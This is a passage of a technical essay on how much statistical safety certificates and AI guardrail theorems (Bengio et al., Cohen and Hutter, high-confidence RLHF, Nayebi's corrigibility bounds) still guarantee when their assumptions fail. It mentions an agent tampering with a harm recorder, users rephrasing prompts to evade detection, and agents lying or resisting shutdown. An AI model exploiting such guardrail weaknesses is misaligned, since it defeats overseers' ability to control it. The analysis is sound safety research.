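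0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸ = 0.006 + 0.031 + 0.081 = 0.118

The same bound that failed less than once in 10³⁸ tests now fails about once in eight. If a is 1% and the bound fails at this rate when an assumption fails (h = 0.118), the total risk is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.118, or about 0.0012, which is over a thousand times δ. A true rate of exactly 5% is the worst case here, since worse robots are easier to catch. At 8%, h would be about 0.011.

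Some inequalities apply to dependent data. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, describe one by Janson that divides Hoeffding's exponent by the "fractional chromatic number". Roughly, this is the smallest number of groups needed to sort the data so that no group contains two dependent items. The 100 copies of a delivery must all go into different groups, so the number here is 100. The exponent drops from 13.8 to 0.138, so the proof supports a failure probability of 0.87 instead of the 0.000001 that the team reported.

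Real evaluation sets can come close to this extreme copying. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes one with 17,942 rows made from nine sentences. The rows are rearrangements of those sentences, so what a model has learned about one sentence affects all of that sentence's rows. If someone applied Hoeffding's inequality to the rows with δ = 10⁻⁶ and saw no errors, they would certify an error rate below 2%. But if all the rows from a sentence were right or wrong together, a model with a true error rate of 5% would show no errors 63% of the time. *KinyaMed* avoids the problem by counting distinct sentences and reporting no result when there are too few.

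*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of 118 rules. A model's results on questions about the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean that the model always gets a rule's questions all right or all wrong. So the roughly 5,000 questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones, which widens the 95% interval around a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

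Milder dependence may do no harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. For the copied deliveries, ρ is 1 and the divisor is 100. If ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 10.9 and the 10,000 episodes would count as about 917. Because Hoeffding's bound is loose, treating 917 as an ordinary sample size, which Kaur considers only a first-order heuristic, still gives h of only about 2 in 100,000. With a at 1%, the assumption term is then 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than δ.

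So whether doubt about the assumptions far outweighs δ depends on h as much as on a. Janson's inequality would not identify the harmless cases, because it accounts for which items are dependent but not how strongly. *Learning from networked examples* (2014) describes a case where the corresponding formula gives an effective sample size of 1 for data that are worth n/2 independent examples.

### What a smaller δ buys

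If the team keeps its 10,000 rows and lowers δ, the margin grows and fewer violations are allowed. The stricter limit also catches some of the bad robots that would have passed because of the copied data.

| δ | Violations allowed among the 100 distinct deliveries | h | Total if a = 0.01 | Total divided by δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.258 | 0.052 | 1.04 |
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 0.258 | 0.0036 | 3.6 |
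| 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.118 | 0.0012 | about 1,200 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 0.037 | 0.00037 | about 370,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 0.037 | 0.00037 | about 370 million |

At δ = 0.05, the sampling term makes up 95% of the total, so the stated figure is about right. Cutting δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ widens the margin from 0.0263 to 0.0322 and cuts the total about threefold. Almost none of that reduction comes from the sampling term, which was already negligible. The next thousandfold cut in δ brings no further improvement, because the wider margin still allows one violation.

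Lowering δ also makes the test harder to pass. A robot with a true rate of 2% would pass the independent test more than 99% of the time at δ = 10⁻⁶, but only about 6% of the time at 10⁻⁹. A team that wants to guard against bad assumptions can instead widen the margin directly, by an amount chosen for that purpose.

The gain disappears if the team reaches the smaller δ by adding more data of the same kind. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ at the old margin takes 15,000 rows. If the faulty script produces them by running the same 100 deliveries 150 times each, the certificate still allows two violations and h is still 0.118. The real risk therefore stays practically the same, although the team reports a risk a thousand times lower.

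With large samples, reducing δ may hardly change the margin. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) certifies mathematical models of decision processes by sampling their unknown parameters. For one benchmark with 25,000 samples, the certified lower bound was 0.733 at 97.5% confidence and 0.73271 at 99.99%. Cutting δ by a factor of 250 therefore lowered the bound by only about 0.0003. That is a good trade if the assumptions hold, but such a small change can offset only a very small error in them.

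A change in the distribution can make h close to 1 at any practical δ. Suppose the team tests its robot in summer, when the violation rate is 1%, and deploys it in winter, when the rate is 6%. The summer test yields the certificate "below 5%" more than 99% of the time at every δ in the table, so with a at 1%, the total stays at roughly 1% or higher. Kaur makes the general argument for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get harmful output from an AI model. Harm may be concentrated on inputs that are very rare in the test but very common in use, so a clean test puts no limit on harm in deployment unless some further assumption links the two.

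### From a false certificate to an accident

A false certificate is not yet an accident, and how much the doubt matters depends on how strict the certified limit is. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an engineer who believes, with doubt x, that a system's failure probability is below y. In the worst case the system fails at rate y if the belief is true and fails every time if it is false. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most

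(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

For the delivery robot, y is 0.05. Entering the whole 0.0012 as x gives 0.0511, so a customer waiting for one delivery has little reason to care about either δ or the copied episodes. The doubt becomes important when y is small. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that an engineer who wants to be sure of a failure probability below 10⁻³ by arguing that it is below 10⁻⁴ needs 99.91% confidence in that argument, a doubt of no more than 0.0009. An engineer who entered δ = 10⁻⁶ as the doubt would easily meet this requirement, but a doubt of 0.0012 is too large. For a required limit of 10⁻⁵, the confidence would have to exceed 99.999%, and they think real experts are unlikely ever to express that much confidence, or to be believed if they did.

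The assumption that a wrong claim means certain failure is very pessimistic. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) replaces it with a worst case that an assessor can defend. In its example, a manufacturer claims an accident probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight, the assessor is 99% confident in the claim, and the probability is at most 10⁻³ if the claim is wrong. The probability of an accident on the next flight is then at most 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁵. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk by Strigini (2025), uses more pessimistic numbers. If 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻², a passenger on a new type faces a risk of up to about one in a thousand.

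These engineers treat x as a degree of belief, whereas δ is a frequency over possible samples. The two can differ widely even when every assumption is sound, because δ limits how often tests go wrong, while the share of issued certificates that are false also depends on how many unsafe systems apply. Suppose 1,000 robots take the test, of which 10 are safe, with a violation rate of 1%, and 990 are unsafe, with a rate of 5%. If the total risk is 0.0012 per test, about 1.2 of the unsafe robots get a certificate, along with nearly all the safe ones, so about one certificate in ten is false.

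### Choosing δ when the assumptions may fail

If the assumption term is a thousand times larger than δ, it is tempting to conclude that a small δ is a waste of money. A simple calculation shows when that is right. Let c be the cost of raising ln(1/δ) by one unit and L the loss from a false certificate. The total cost is

c·ln(1/δ) + L[(1 − a)δ + a·h]

If h does not depend on δ, as when the team keeps the margin fixed and buys more data of the same kind, then L·a·h is a constant. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives −c/δ + L(1 − a) = 0, and so

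δ = c / (L(1 − a))

The best δ hardly depends on a. For the robot's margin of 0.0263, raising ln(1/δ) by 1 takes about 724 more episodes. If an episode costs $1 and a false certificate costs $1 billion, the best δ is 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ when the assumptions are certain to hold (a = 0), 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ when a is 1%, and 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ when a is 10%.

If the team settles for δ = 10⁻⁴ because its total risk is already about 0.0012, the total rises by only 8%, but the team adds about $98,000 to its expected loss to save about $3,600 on episodes. The smaller δ is therefore worth paying for, even though other causes account for most of the risk.

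Further spending should go toward reducing a rather than δ. At the best δ, the expected loss from unlucky samples is exactly c, or $724, while the expected loss from failed assumptions is about $1.18 million. Another tenfold cut in δ would cost $1,667 and save about $650, whereas halving a would save about $590,000. An audit of the test script that halved a would be worth buying at almost any realistic price.

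A fixed budget changes this answer. If the team has only $3,600 left and must choose between more episodes and an audit that would halve a, it should buy the audit and accept the looser δ, because the money does more good that way. This justifies the looser δ only if the team actually spends the money on the audit.

If the team lets the margin grow as δ shrinks, a smaller δ also lowers h, and the best δ is somewhat stricter than the formula gives, provided that the cost c is unchanged. In practice, c then reflects good robots refused instead of extra episodes, and it can rise very steeply, as the 2% robot showed.

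The calculation also assumes that the cost grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating and monitoring risks from AI, combines guarantees whose data requirements grow with ln(1/δ) and others whose bounds grow in proportion to 1/δ. If the cost is k/δ instead, the best δ is √(k/(L(1 − a))). With k at $1 and the same loss of $1 billion, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Doubt about the assumptions still makes almost no difference to the best δ, but setting δ to one in a million would be expensive.

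Kaur also derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose deploying an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing. To justify deployment, a clean test (one that reports no harm) must then be at most a hundredth as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. That takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe model does harm on 1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.5%, or about 92,000 if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%. Doubt about the set-up can limit how strong this evidence gets. If there is a 1% chance that the scoring script is broken and reports no harm whatever the model does, an unsafe model has at least a 1% chance of a clean test. However many prompts are used, a clean test is then at least a hundredth as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. A regulator who considers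 an unsafe deployment 1,000 times worse than a delay could therefore never get enough evidence from this test alone.

### Many certificates that share an assumption

So far the team has issued one certificate. When it issues N of them, it can use the union bound, adding up their failure probabilities to limit the chance that any of them fails, even if the tests aren't independent. The same rule applies inside a single proof. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) has a "delta ledger" that gives a share of δ to each kind of sampling error that could break its guarantee, and the shares add up to at most 3δ/4. If δ were one in a million, a more careful proof could recover the unused quarter, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. An extra line for assumption failure, at the 0.0012 of the copied episodes, would be thousands of times larger than that quarter.

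Across many certificates, however, the sampling term grows and a shared assumption can still fail only once. Suppose a company certifies 10,000 different robots with the same test script, which has a 1% chance of being faulty. Let h_N be the chance that at least one certificate is false if the script is faulty. Then

P(at least one false certificate) ≤ (1 − a)Nδ + a·h_N

With N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the sampling term Nδ is 0.01, the same as a. Even if h_N is 1, that is half of the total risk of about 0.02. Cutting δ to 10⁻⁹ would halve the total, and further cuts would make almost no difference. Someone who calls a δ of one in a million needlessly strict may therefore be overlooking how many certificates the company issues.

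Counting false certificates changes the comparison. Suppose all 10,000 robots have a true rate of 5% and the faulty script copies episodes as before. Unlucky samples produce at most 0.01 false certificates on average, while the faulty script produces 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.118, or about 12. The ratio is the same as for one certificate. But the 12 is an average over two outcomes, since 99% of the time the script is sound and adds no false certificates, and 1% of the time the company issues about 1,180 at once. The company should look at the chance of at least one false certificate if a single one would ruin it, and at the average if the losses add up. An insurer would also worry about the 1,180.

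Luo and colleagues, who raised the problem of clustered failures for vehicle fleets, found that missed warnings were not highly correlated in two sets of real driving data. This result is reassuring about similar situations on the road, but it does not rule out a fault in the software that every car runs.

Separate assumptions would spread out the false certificates without reducing their average number. If each of the 10,000 robots had its own script, each with an independent 1% chance of the same fault, the company would still expect about 12 false certificates, and it would be practically certain to issue at least one. The sampling term would then never become as large as the other term, because both would grow with N.

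The best δ for the company with the shared script does not depend on the number of certificates, N. Each certificate needs its own episodes, so the cost of testing grows in proportion to N, as does the expected loss from unlucky samples. Minimizing N·c·ln(1/δ) + L[(1 − a)Nδ + a·h_N], with h_N held constant, gives c/(L(1 − a)) again. At that δ and the earlier prices, unlucky samples account for an expected loss of about $7 million and the shared script for up to $10 million, so the company has reason to spend heavily on checking the script but not to relax δ.

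## What safety theorems promise when their assumptions fail

A theorem of the form "if A holds, the certificate is false with probability at most δ" puts no limit on h, the chance that the certificate is false when A fails. One could calculate h for the copied deliveries only because the example specified exactly what had gone wrong, which real teams rarely know. When A fails, sometimes the guarantee disappears altogether, and sometimes it weakens by an amount that depends on how far A is from true. Finding out which requires checking where the proof uses A.

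### A guardrail that never drops the true theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a check that blocks an AI agent's action if it is too likely to cause harm. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee acts only when every member puts the chance of harm below some limit, the true chance is below that limit too. But with enough theories, almost any action will be disastrous according to at least one of them, so the guardrail has to ignore implausible theories without ever dropping the true one.

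Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule turns into a posterior probability as observations arrive. Let p₀ be the prior of the true theory and pₜ its posterior after t observations. When a new observation z arrives,

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ × P\*(z) / M(z)

Here P\*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and M(z) is the average probability across all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Now take the reciprocal, Wₜ = 1/pₜ, and average its next value over the observations that might come. The true theory produces z with probability P\*(z), so

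E[Wₜ₊₁] = Σ P\*(z) × Wₜ × M(z)/P\*(z) = Wₜ × Σ M(z) ≤ Wₜ

The P\*(z) cancels, and the remaining sum is at most 1. So W never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how high such a process can ever climb. The probability that W ever reaches W₀/δ is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price is W. If the price had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold at some point, you could buy the stock, wait to sell at that level and make money on average, which is impossible with a price that never rises on average. Turned back into posteriors, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

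pₜ ≥ δ × p₀ at all times t

With δ = 0.01, a true theory that starts at 10% has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 0.1%.

The guardrail uses this to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. This combined posterior never exceeds 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is kept. If α is smaller than δ × p₀, the true theory therefore stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The guardrail then calculates the chance of harm from a proposed action under every theory in the set and takes the highest. As long as the true theory is in the set, the true chance of harm cannot be higher than this.

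The result is strong because it covers every action and every moment at once and does not need i.i.d. sampling, so the data may change as the agent learns. (With i.i.d. data, a simpler rule looks at only one cautious theory, but it works only after "sufficiently" many observations, and the theorem does not give a number.) The result does need realizability, which means that the process that generates the observations is one of the theories. The cancellation depends on this. If the observations come from some other process q, then the sum contains the ratio q(z)/P(z) for each theory P, and nothing prevents W from growing.

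### The price of a small prior

Realizability alone is not enough, because the true theory's prior also determines how small the cut-off α must be. A common prior halves a theory's probability for each additional bit needed to write it down. A true theory of 100 bits, about as much information as twelve typed characters, would then have a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. With δ = 0.01, α must be below about 8 × 10⁻³³.

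Suppose one theory has half of the posterior probability. The other half could be split among about 6 × 10³¹ theories, each just above this cut-off, and the guardrail would have to check them all. At a billion theories per second, that would take about two million billion years for a single action. Bengio and colleagues list the search for a cautious theory as an open problem and hope that neural networks can learn to find one quickly. If a network missed the true theory, the guarantee would no longer hold, just as if that theory had been left out from the start.

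Data can shrink the set. If a wrong theory starts with the same probability as the true one and assigns each observation half the probability that the true theory does, 107 observations will push it below the cut-off. Making δ a thousand times smaller adds only another ten, so here too a tiny δ requires little extra data. But if a theory agrees with the true one about everything seen so far, and differs only about an action that nobody has tried, its probability relative to the true theory never falls. The guardrail may then forbid a harmless action indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their experiment with an exploding slot machine, the guardrail rejected almost everything when α was close to zero.

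A designer who finds this too cautious can raise α, but that weakens the guarantee. The smallest δ the theorem supports is α/p₀. If α is 10⁻¹² and the prior p₀ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is about 10¹⁸, and since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem guarantees nothing. Nobody knows p₀, because nobody knows which theory is true. A designer can therefore enter δ = 0.01 and run a guardrail whose α is too large to support it, and the output won't show the discrepancy.

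The true theory must also be right about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that agree on everything except that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when the system *records* harm. As long as the recorder works, no observation can distinguish the two theories, so their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. A small enough α very probably keeps both in the set. If the true theory also counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt. Once the recorder has failed, however, the observations no longer come from the true theory, and the theorem no longer applies.

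### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The guardrail builds on an earlier design in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). Its pessimistic agent collects the most probable world-models until they cover a share β of the posterior, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. The agent hands the decision to a mentor, such as a human, when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

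Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. For any unprecedented event E that is not too hard to compute, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior of the true world-model. To see where c comes from, imagine a "doom" model that agrees with the true model until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. As long as E has not happened, no observation can tell the two apart, so the ratio c between their probabilities never changes. If the doom model is among those the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

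The product c × w is the doom model's prior. At β = 0.95 the bound is 0.05/(c × w), which is below 1 only if that prior is above 5%. If the prior is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the designer wants a failure probability of 1%, then 1 − β must be about 8 × 10⁻³³, the same figure as for the guardrail.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the small prior is less of a problem than it looks. If the mentor takes the first N actions, the posterior after those actions can serve as the new prior, in which the true model's share could be quite large. They are right about w, but this doesn't help with c. An event that takes 50 bits to specify might have a c of around 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵, and no amount of experience before the event changes that. So the agent has to be correspondingly pessimistic, however well it knows the ordinary world.

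The reply, like the whole proof, also depends on the true environment being one of the agent's models. Experience raises the true model's probability only if the agent's set includes that model. Cohen and Hutter note that the set of all computable models (strictly, a slightly larger set) would be big enough to make this assumption harmless, but nobody can compute with that set. Their safety theorem uses smaller sets, limited by running time and memory, and assumes that the true environment falls within those limits, which it may not.

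### A fair coin that none of the theories describes

Suppose an agent watches flips of a fair coin. It considers only two theories, that the chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.9, and gives each a prior of one half. Neither theory is true, so the model is misspecified.

The theory that fits better wins. The usual measure of fit is relative entropy, the average amount per observation by which a theory's log-probability falls short of the true one. For the 0.4 theory it is

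½ ln(0.5/0.4) + ½ ln(0.5/0.6) = 0.020

and for the 0.9 theory it is 0.511. So each flip moves the log-odds towards 0.4 by 0.49 on average. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds in favor of 0.4 are about 2 × 10²¹ to 1. With more flips they grow without limit, with probability 1.

Suppose the theories also disagree about an action the agent has not tried. The 0.4 theory predicts no chance of harm, the 0.9 theory predicts certain harm, and the true chance is 30%. At first both theories are in the guardrail's set, so the highest predicted chance is 100% and the guardrail blocks the action. With δ = 10⁻⁶, α has to be just under 5 × 10⁻⁷ to satisfy the theorem for either theory, and the 0.9 theory typically falls below that threshold and leaves the set after about 30 flips. From then on, the guardrail reports a 0% chance of harm and allows the action. The bound therefore fails with probability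 1, though it was supposed to hold at all times with probability 99.9999%.

Cutting δ to 10⁻¹² delays the failure by about 28 flips. In the notation used earlier, h is 1 at every δ.

A wrong theory that predicts the coin well can be completely wrong about harm, because the flips test only its predictions about the coin. The error is much smaller if harm is something the agent observes. If harm simply means heads, for example, the guardrail settles on a 40% chance when the truth is 50%. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the error in such cases. If a theory's relative entropy is k, its probability for any event within a single observation is off by at most √(k/2), which is 0.10 for the 0.4 theory. A designer could add this maximum error to the guardrail's estimate, if someone could bound k.

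Bengio and colleagues give a coin example in which two theories put the probability of heads equally far from the truth, such as 0.4 and 0.6 for a fair coin. Neither theory fits better, so the agent's belief never settles. The log-odds follow a random walk, and 100 more heads than tails in 10,000 flips, a deviation of one standard deviation, favors 0.6 by 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. A long enough run of tails then makes the agent just as sure of 0.4. If the two theories disagree about harm, the guardrail will alternate between forbidding an action and allowing it, with near certainty each time.

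### Can anyone check realizability?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned essay from 2026, argues that the realizability condition is circular. Enforcing it would require verifying that the system's set of theories includes one that models the world correctly in every respect that matters for harm. For a system that works across open-ended domains, the essay argues, this amounts to verifying that its world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve. LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI safety, posted an automated notice rejecting the essay under its rule against text written with a language model. The essay therefore has no authority of its own, but readers can check its argument against the theorem.

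The argument is only partly right. Knowing that a set contains the truth is a weaker requirement than knowing which member is true, and the theorem helps get from the first to the second. A hospital may be confident that a patient has one of five diseases without knowing which, and a treatment that is safe for all five is then safe for the patient. In narrow domains like this, experts can sometimes justify the list. The set of all computable models contains every computable environment by construction, so no one has to inspect the world to confirm that it does. The obstacle in that case is the amount of computation required.

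The essay is most convincing about systems that must be both practical and general. Anyone who trims the set of theories to make it searchable must judge which ones can safely be removed, and a mistake in that judgment is as hard to detect as one in a conventional safety case. The error may not show up in the agent's data either. In the coin example, 10,000 flips would show that neither theory fits, because about 50% would be heads. But a set that includes the correct 0.5 probability of heads and is wrong only about the untried action would pass every test on the flips.

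The essay's further claim that nothing remains of the guarantee if realizability fails is too strong for i.i.d. data. Bengio and colleagues point out that the posterior then concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. This helps with events that resemble the data, as with a guardrail that is off by 0.10. It offers no protection against the untried action, because a theory can predict the data closely and still be wrong about harm that the data don't cover.

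Bengio and colleagues' other suggestion is to derive bounds that need only partial theories, which might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything. People reason this way when they consider what could go wrong with a risky decision without trying to explain the whole world. For the delivery robot, a partial theory could describe how brakes behave on ice and ignore the rest of the city. This would make the condition easier to meet, but no theorem supports the approach yet. Someone would also have to show that the partial theories cover every way harm can occur.

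### When the data come from the wrong distribution

A failure of i.i.d. sampling is easier to measure, at least in principle. Let P be the distribution that the theorem assumes for all the data together and Q the actual one. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event, and Cohen and Hutter use the same measure to compare world-models. "The certificate is false" is also an event. Its probability under P is at most δ, so

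Q(certificate false) ≤ P(certificate false) + d ≤ δ + d

The argument relies only on the method's original guarantee, so it applies to Hoeffding's inequality, the t-test and any other bound with a stated δ.

The increase can be as large as d. For example, the scoring script with a 1% chance of being broken changes the distribution of the log by about 0.01, and it raises an unsafe robot's chance of a false certificate by almost the same amount.

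The distance d is between distributions of the whole data set, so small differences per episode can accumulate. If each of 10,000 independent episodes comes from a distribution at distance d₁ from the assumed one, d can be as large as about 10,000 × d₁. A difference of one in a million per episode could therefore raise the failure probability by as much as 0.01. No one could rule out such a difference from the test alone, because an event with a probability of one in a million would be absent from 99% of tests of this size.

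For a test that counts violations, this is far too pessimistic. Suppose the test episodes are i.i.d. but the deployment distribution differs from the test distribution by d₁ per episode. A violation is an event, so its rate in deployment is at most d₁ higher than in the test, and the team can raise the limit by d₁ and leave δ unchanged. With 200 violations, the certificate changes from "below 4.63%" to "below 4.63% + d₁", still with δ = 10⁻⁶. A d₁ of one in a million is negligible, and a d₁ of 0.3 percentage points keeps the limit under 5%. But for a robot that breaks the rule in 1% of episodes in summer and 6% in winter, d₁ is at least 0.05, so the limit would have to be at least 5 percentage points higher.

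So a team that can bound d₁ loses little if it puts the allowance in the right place. But a test in one season gives no information about another, so the bound on d₁ must come from another source.

### From i.i.d. data to exchangeable data

The driver warning system of Luo and colleagues uses conformal prediction, which requires the data to be exchangeable but doesn't require them to be i.i.d. Their training data could be short clips from different road scenes. Several clips from one later scene would depend on each other, but each clip alone could still be exchangeable with the training clips.

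The proof relies on ranking the scores. Suppose a simulator scores how alarming each situation looks, and the team has 19 past situations that turned out to be dangerous. The team sets the warning to sound whenever a score is at least as high as the lowest of the 19. A new dangerous situation then goes without a warning only if its score is the lowest of all 20. If every ordering is equally likely, the chance of that is 1 in 20, or 5%. A poor simulator will cause many false alarms, but the chance of missing a dangerous situation will still be 5%.

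Only 19 cases are needed because this 5% is an average over samples of past cases as well as over new ones, with no separate δ. If the cases are i.i.d., the chance that a warning system tuned this way has a true miss rate above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. A company that wanted to be 99.9999% sure that the system it installs has a true miss rate of at most 5% would need many more cases and a guarantee of the earlier kind, with a separate δ.

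Exchangeability still rules out most changes over time. If the 19 cases come from summer and the new one from winter, their order matters. Only the new case comes from a different distribution, so by the total variation argument, the chance of a missed warning is at most 5% + d₁, where d₁ is the distance between the summer and winter distributions.

Later methods correct for shifts that someone can describe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes methods that give more weight to past cases resembling the new situation, including when a model's own choices determine which data come next. The paper's own method addresses a remaining problem, which is how an agent can move from a safe policy (a rule for choosing actions) towards a more ambitious one it has not tried, without exceeding a tolerated level of risk, r.

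The agent knows how often each policy would take each action. If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the old one, the method counts past results of that action double. It also caps this ratio at a value β, so that the capped policy never strays too far from the safe one. Starting with a very small β, it raises the cap step by step and stops before the reweighted losses exceed r, counting the next, unseen case as a possible worst case. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most

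r + max(r, B − r) × s

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one data point were replaced. With r = 0.2, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.24.

The theorem assumes that the starting policy's true risk is at most r, although the user may choose a loose r if little is known. It also assumes that the agent can calculate the probabilities of its own actions. The proof uses exact weights, which require too much computation in practice. The working version approximates them by treating all past policies as one mixture and estimating the largest weight from samples, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

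The most important condition is that only the agent's behavior changes, while the mix of situations it meets stays the same. Prinster and colleagues say that if this mix drifts, users may have to recalibrate or accept some loss of control over the risk. They also stress that the guarantee is an average over situations. A medical chatbot could stay within the risk limit r overall while doing badly on questions about one rare disease. The method accounts for distribution shift caused by the agent's own behavior, which earlier guarantees had to assume away. It can do this because the change in the agent's behavior is known exactly, unlike future changes in users or the weather.

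### What high-confidence RLHF takes as given

The safety guarantee of High-confidence RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a language-model method by Chittepu and colleagues, depends on definitions as well as assumptions. Its proof assumes that the harm scores in the safety test are i.i.d. and normally distributed. A language model counts as unsafe if its average score from the cost model, which rates harm, exceeds a threshold over prompts from a fixed distribution. If the method returns "no solution found", that counts as safe by definition.

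Chittepu and colleagues themselves discuss the weak point, which is that prompts can change after training. Users may rephrase requests to evade detection, and harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common. Suppose the average harm score is −1 on ordinary prompts and +4 on hostile ones, and a model counts as safe if its overall average is at most zero. With 5% hostile prompts, the overall average is −0.75 and the model is safe. At 25% it is +0.25, and the same model is unsafe. The safety test cannot detect this in advance, however small δ is.

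The theorem and the certificate can both be true even when the cost model is wrong. For example, if the cost model gives low scores to dangerous medical advice, people can get hurt without contradicting either one. A designer who checks only whether the theorem's assumptions hold would miss this error.

The certificate also relies on a fixed threshold, such as zero, but the cost model's training objective does not determine which score corresponds to "acceptable". The model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as more harmful, and the objective depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, used extra terms that pushed scores up for harmful answers and down for harmless ones, which would help to fix the zero point. Chittepu and colleagues deliberately left these terms out.

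In 30 trials of the guarantee with δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate had been 10%, there would have been about a 4% chance of seeing no failures, so this is decent evidence that the rate is below δ under the test's conditions. But the trials judged safety by the same criterion on held-out data, so they could have revealed a bad normal approximation, though not a bad cost model or a change in the prompts.

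### Model error as a term in the bound

Some theorems allow for an imperfect model by including its error in the bound. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five separate objectives: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Fixed weights prevent the task from ever outweighing the safety objectives.

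In practice the agent has to learn these objectives and will get them slightly wrong. Let ε_model be the largest error in its total score, and ε_ctrl the amount by which its planning falls short of the best possible. For a single decision, Nayebi shows that

P(failure) ≤ C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where failure means that the agent acts without waiting for approval, shuts itself down, lies or has an irreversible effect. C is the sum of 1/Δ₁, 1/Δ₂ and 1/Δ₃, and each Δ is a margin by which the weights favor safe behavior over unsafe behavior. If all three margins are 1 and planning is perfect, the bound is 12 × ε_model, so an error of 0.001 gives a failure probability of at most 1.2%.

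This is a clear improvement on a theorem that holds only at zero error, because a team can see how fast the guarantee weakens as the error grows. A critic who thinks the error is 0.01 rather than 0.001 can calculate that the bound becomes 12%.

The version for many decisions is much weaker, and its conditions are hard to meet. Future rounds are discounted by a factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, the next round matters 90% as much as this one. Each margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the task's largest possible payoff. The third margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, and S includes four weights at least as large as the fourth, so this margin is below S/4. The condition can therefore hold only if 2γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/4, so γ must be below 1/9. No choice of weights satisfies this condition for an agent that plans ahead in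 any ordinary sense. The bound also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. With γ below 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. If the margin terms again add up to 3, a 1% failure probability then requires an ε_model below about 2 × 10⁻¹².

Even for a single decision, applying the theorem requires a value for ε_model, the largest error over all possible histories, and no finite test can measure that without further assumptions. In the abstract, Nayebi refers to learning each objective to a small mean-squared error, which a team can estimate from samples, but the theorem uses the maximum error. Suppose the learned score is perfect except on one history in a million, where it rates a lie as the truth and is off by 2. The mean-squared error is 4 × 10⁻⁶, which looks excellent, but the maximum error is 2, and the bound on the failure probability is 24.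 Nayebi fairly describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of "data coverage and generalization", but this leaves ε_model without a value.

A safety margin for error has the same problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, compared with staying silent. The designer can lower the threshold to allow for estimation error, but lowering it by 0.5 only protects against estimates that are up to 0.5 too low, so the designer still needs to know how wrong the estimates can be.

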